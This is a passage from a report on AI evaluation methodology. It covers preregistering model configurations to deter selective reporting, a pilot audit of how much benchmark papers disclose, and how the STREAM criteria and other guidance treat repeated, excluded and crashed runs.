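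Researchers could also register many configurations privately and publish only the one that works. If each independently had a 27% chance of working on the next model, five registrations would give an 80% chance of at least one success. Thomas and colleagues point out that this is a weakness of preregistration in general. The AsPredicted registry blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the OSF registry makes registrations public after a delay. These measures help, but a researcher could still spread registrations across several sites or word them differently.

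Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not give the same protection. Four of the six later models had at least one configuration that worked, so a researcher could search again and probably find one.

To check whether the safeguard also hides real effects, the team resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The confidence intervals overlapped for every effect size, which rules out a large loss of sensitivity but not a small one.

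The delay is short, since a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next eligible model. Whether the method is suitable depends more on the paper's claim than on the delay. It works well when a study uses a model as a measuring instrument, for example to label food diaries, because another model can do the same job. A paper about how well one named model performs can't switch to that model's successor, so its best equivalent is to test the model on tasks that nobody has used during development.

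### What benchmark papers disclose

Few studies have measured how much evaluation papers disclose. Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, test agents. The other four are older tests in which a model answers questions or writes short programs.

A single auditor scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields, using the paper and its public code repository. A 0 means the information is absent, 0.5 means it is partly there, and 1 means it is disclosed. A paper's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores in the fields that apply to it.

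| Field | Mean for 8 agent papers | Mean for 4 static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks used and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness, tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings, date and passes per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures by cause | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The field for failures is the most relevant to denominators. For full marks, a paper had to name the types of failure, count them and link them to tasks. Only one agent paper, AgentBench, did so. It gives separate figures for runs that exceeded the context limit, used an invalid format, took an invalid action or ran out of turns. The SWE-bench paper, which discusses typical mistakes without counting them, scored zero.

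Without the harness field, which doesn't apply to the static papers, the agent average would be 0.36, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores contradict their claim that this field pulls the average down. Part of the gap between static and agent papers may come from uneven scoring of costs. They gave the paper for MBPP, a static benchmark, full marks for reporting training compute, but gave SWE-bench zero even though it reported training time for one model. If MBPP had also received zero, the static average would fall to 0.59.

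The audit is too small to describe the whole field, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi call it a pilot. For two of the agent papers, they had only the abstract and the repository, which may have lowered those scores. A second auditor could reasonably have scored several entries differently. Moghadasi and Ghaderi planned to include fifteen papers and excluded three, but they explain only two of the exclusions.

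The audit provides even less evidence about current practice, because it covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not later papers that report results on them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect a 2025 paper with SWE-bench results to score higher on the harness field. Testing this would require an audit of recent results papers.

A paper could also score 1.0 without saying how many runs it attempted. The file that Moghadasi and Ghaderi want harnesses to produce has entries for the number of tasks, the passes per task and failures by cause, including environment errors, but none for runs started, repeated or excluded.

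### What the guidance asks for

One of the 28 criteria in STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological tests, concerns the number of runs. The summary checklist refers to the runs "conducted", but the full criterion requires the number "included for the statistics reported". A developer that ran a benchmark twelve times and based its average on ten could meet the full criterion by reporting only ten.

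Other criteria make selection easier to see. If a developer used only some of a test's questions, it must give the original number of questions and explain how it chose the subset. It must also report results under other important conditions, such as weaker safeguards, or say that it didn't test any.

McCaslin and colleagues require developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion about risk. For full credit, developers must also say whether they registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Preregistration itself is not required, so a developer that did not preregister can still meet the criterion by saying so.

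The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is stricter about development. Evaluators should record each change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it and its effect, and list the settings they discarded. They should also divide the tasks into three separate sets, with two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

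Those shares would make results on a small benchmark much less precise. The invented team would have only 10 to 15 of its 50 tasks left for the final result, and its margin of error would grow from about 12.5 points to between 23 and 28. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of each set usually matters more.

The network calls preregistration best practice, but only in its list of terms. There it defines preregistration as a team reviewing and approving its experiments and draft reports before starting work with the model. The definition doesn't require the team to publish the plan, so outsiders may be unable to check it.

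| Topic | STREAM | The network's guidance | The file proposed by Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Number behind the reported statistics | Several per task, with the number documented | Passes per task |
| Discarded prompts and settings | How the prompts were designed | A record of what was tried and dropped | No entry |
| Preregistration | Whether the interpretation was registered | Best practice, in the list of terms | No entry |
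| Attempted runs | No request | No request | No entry |
| Excluded or repeated runs | No request for counts | Document problems and fixes, but no counts | Failures by cause only |

The network also leaves tests of agents outside its scope, although agent runs are long and can fail in many ways. It refers evaluators to other documents, including the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, the US standards institute's guidance on automated benchmarks. The network takes three design principles from that draft: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be kept under control. None of the three covers what to do with a run that crashed.
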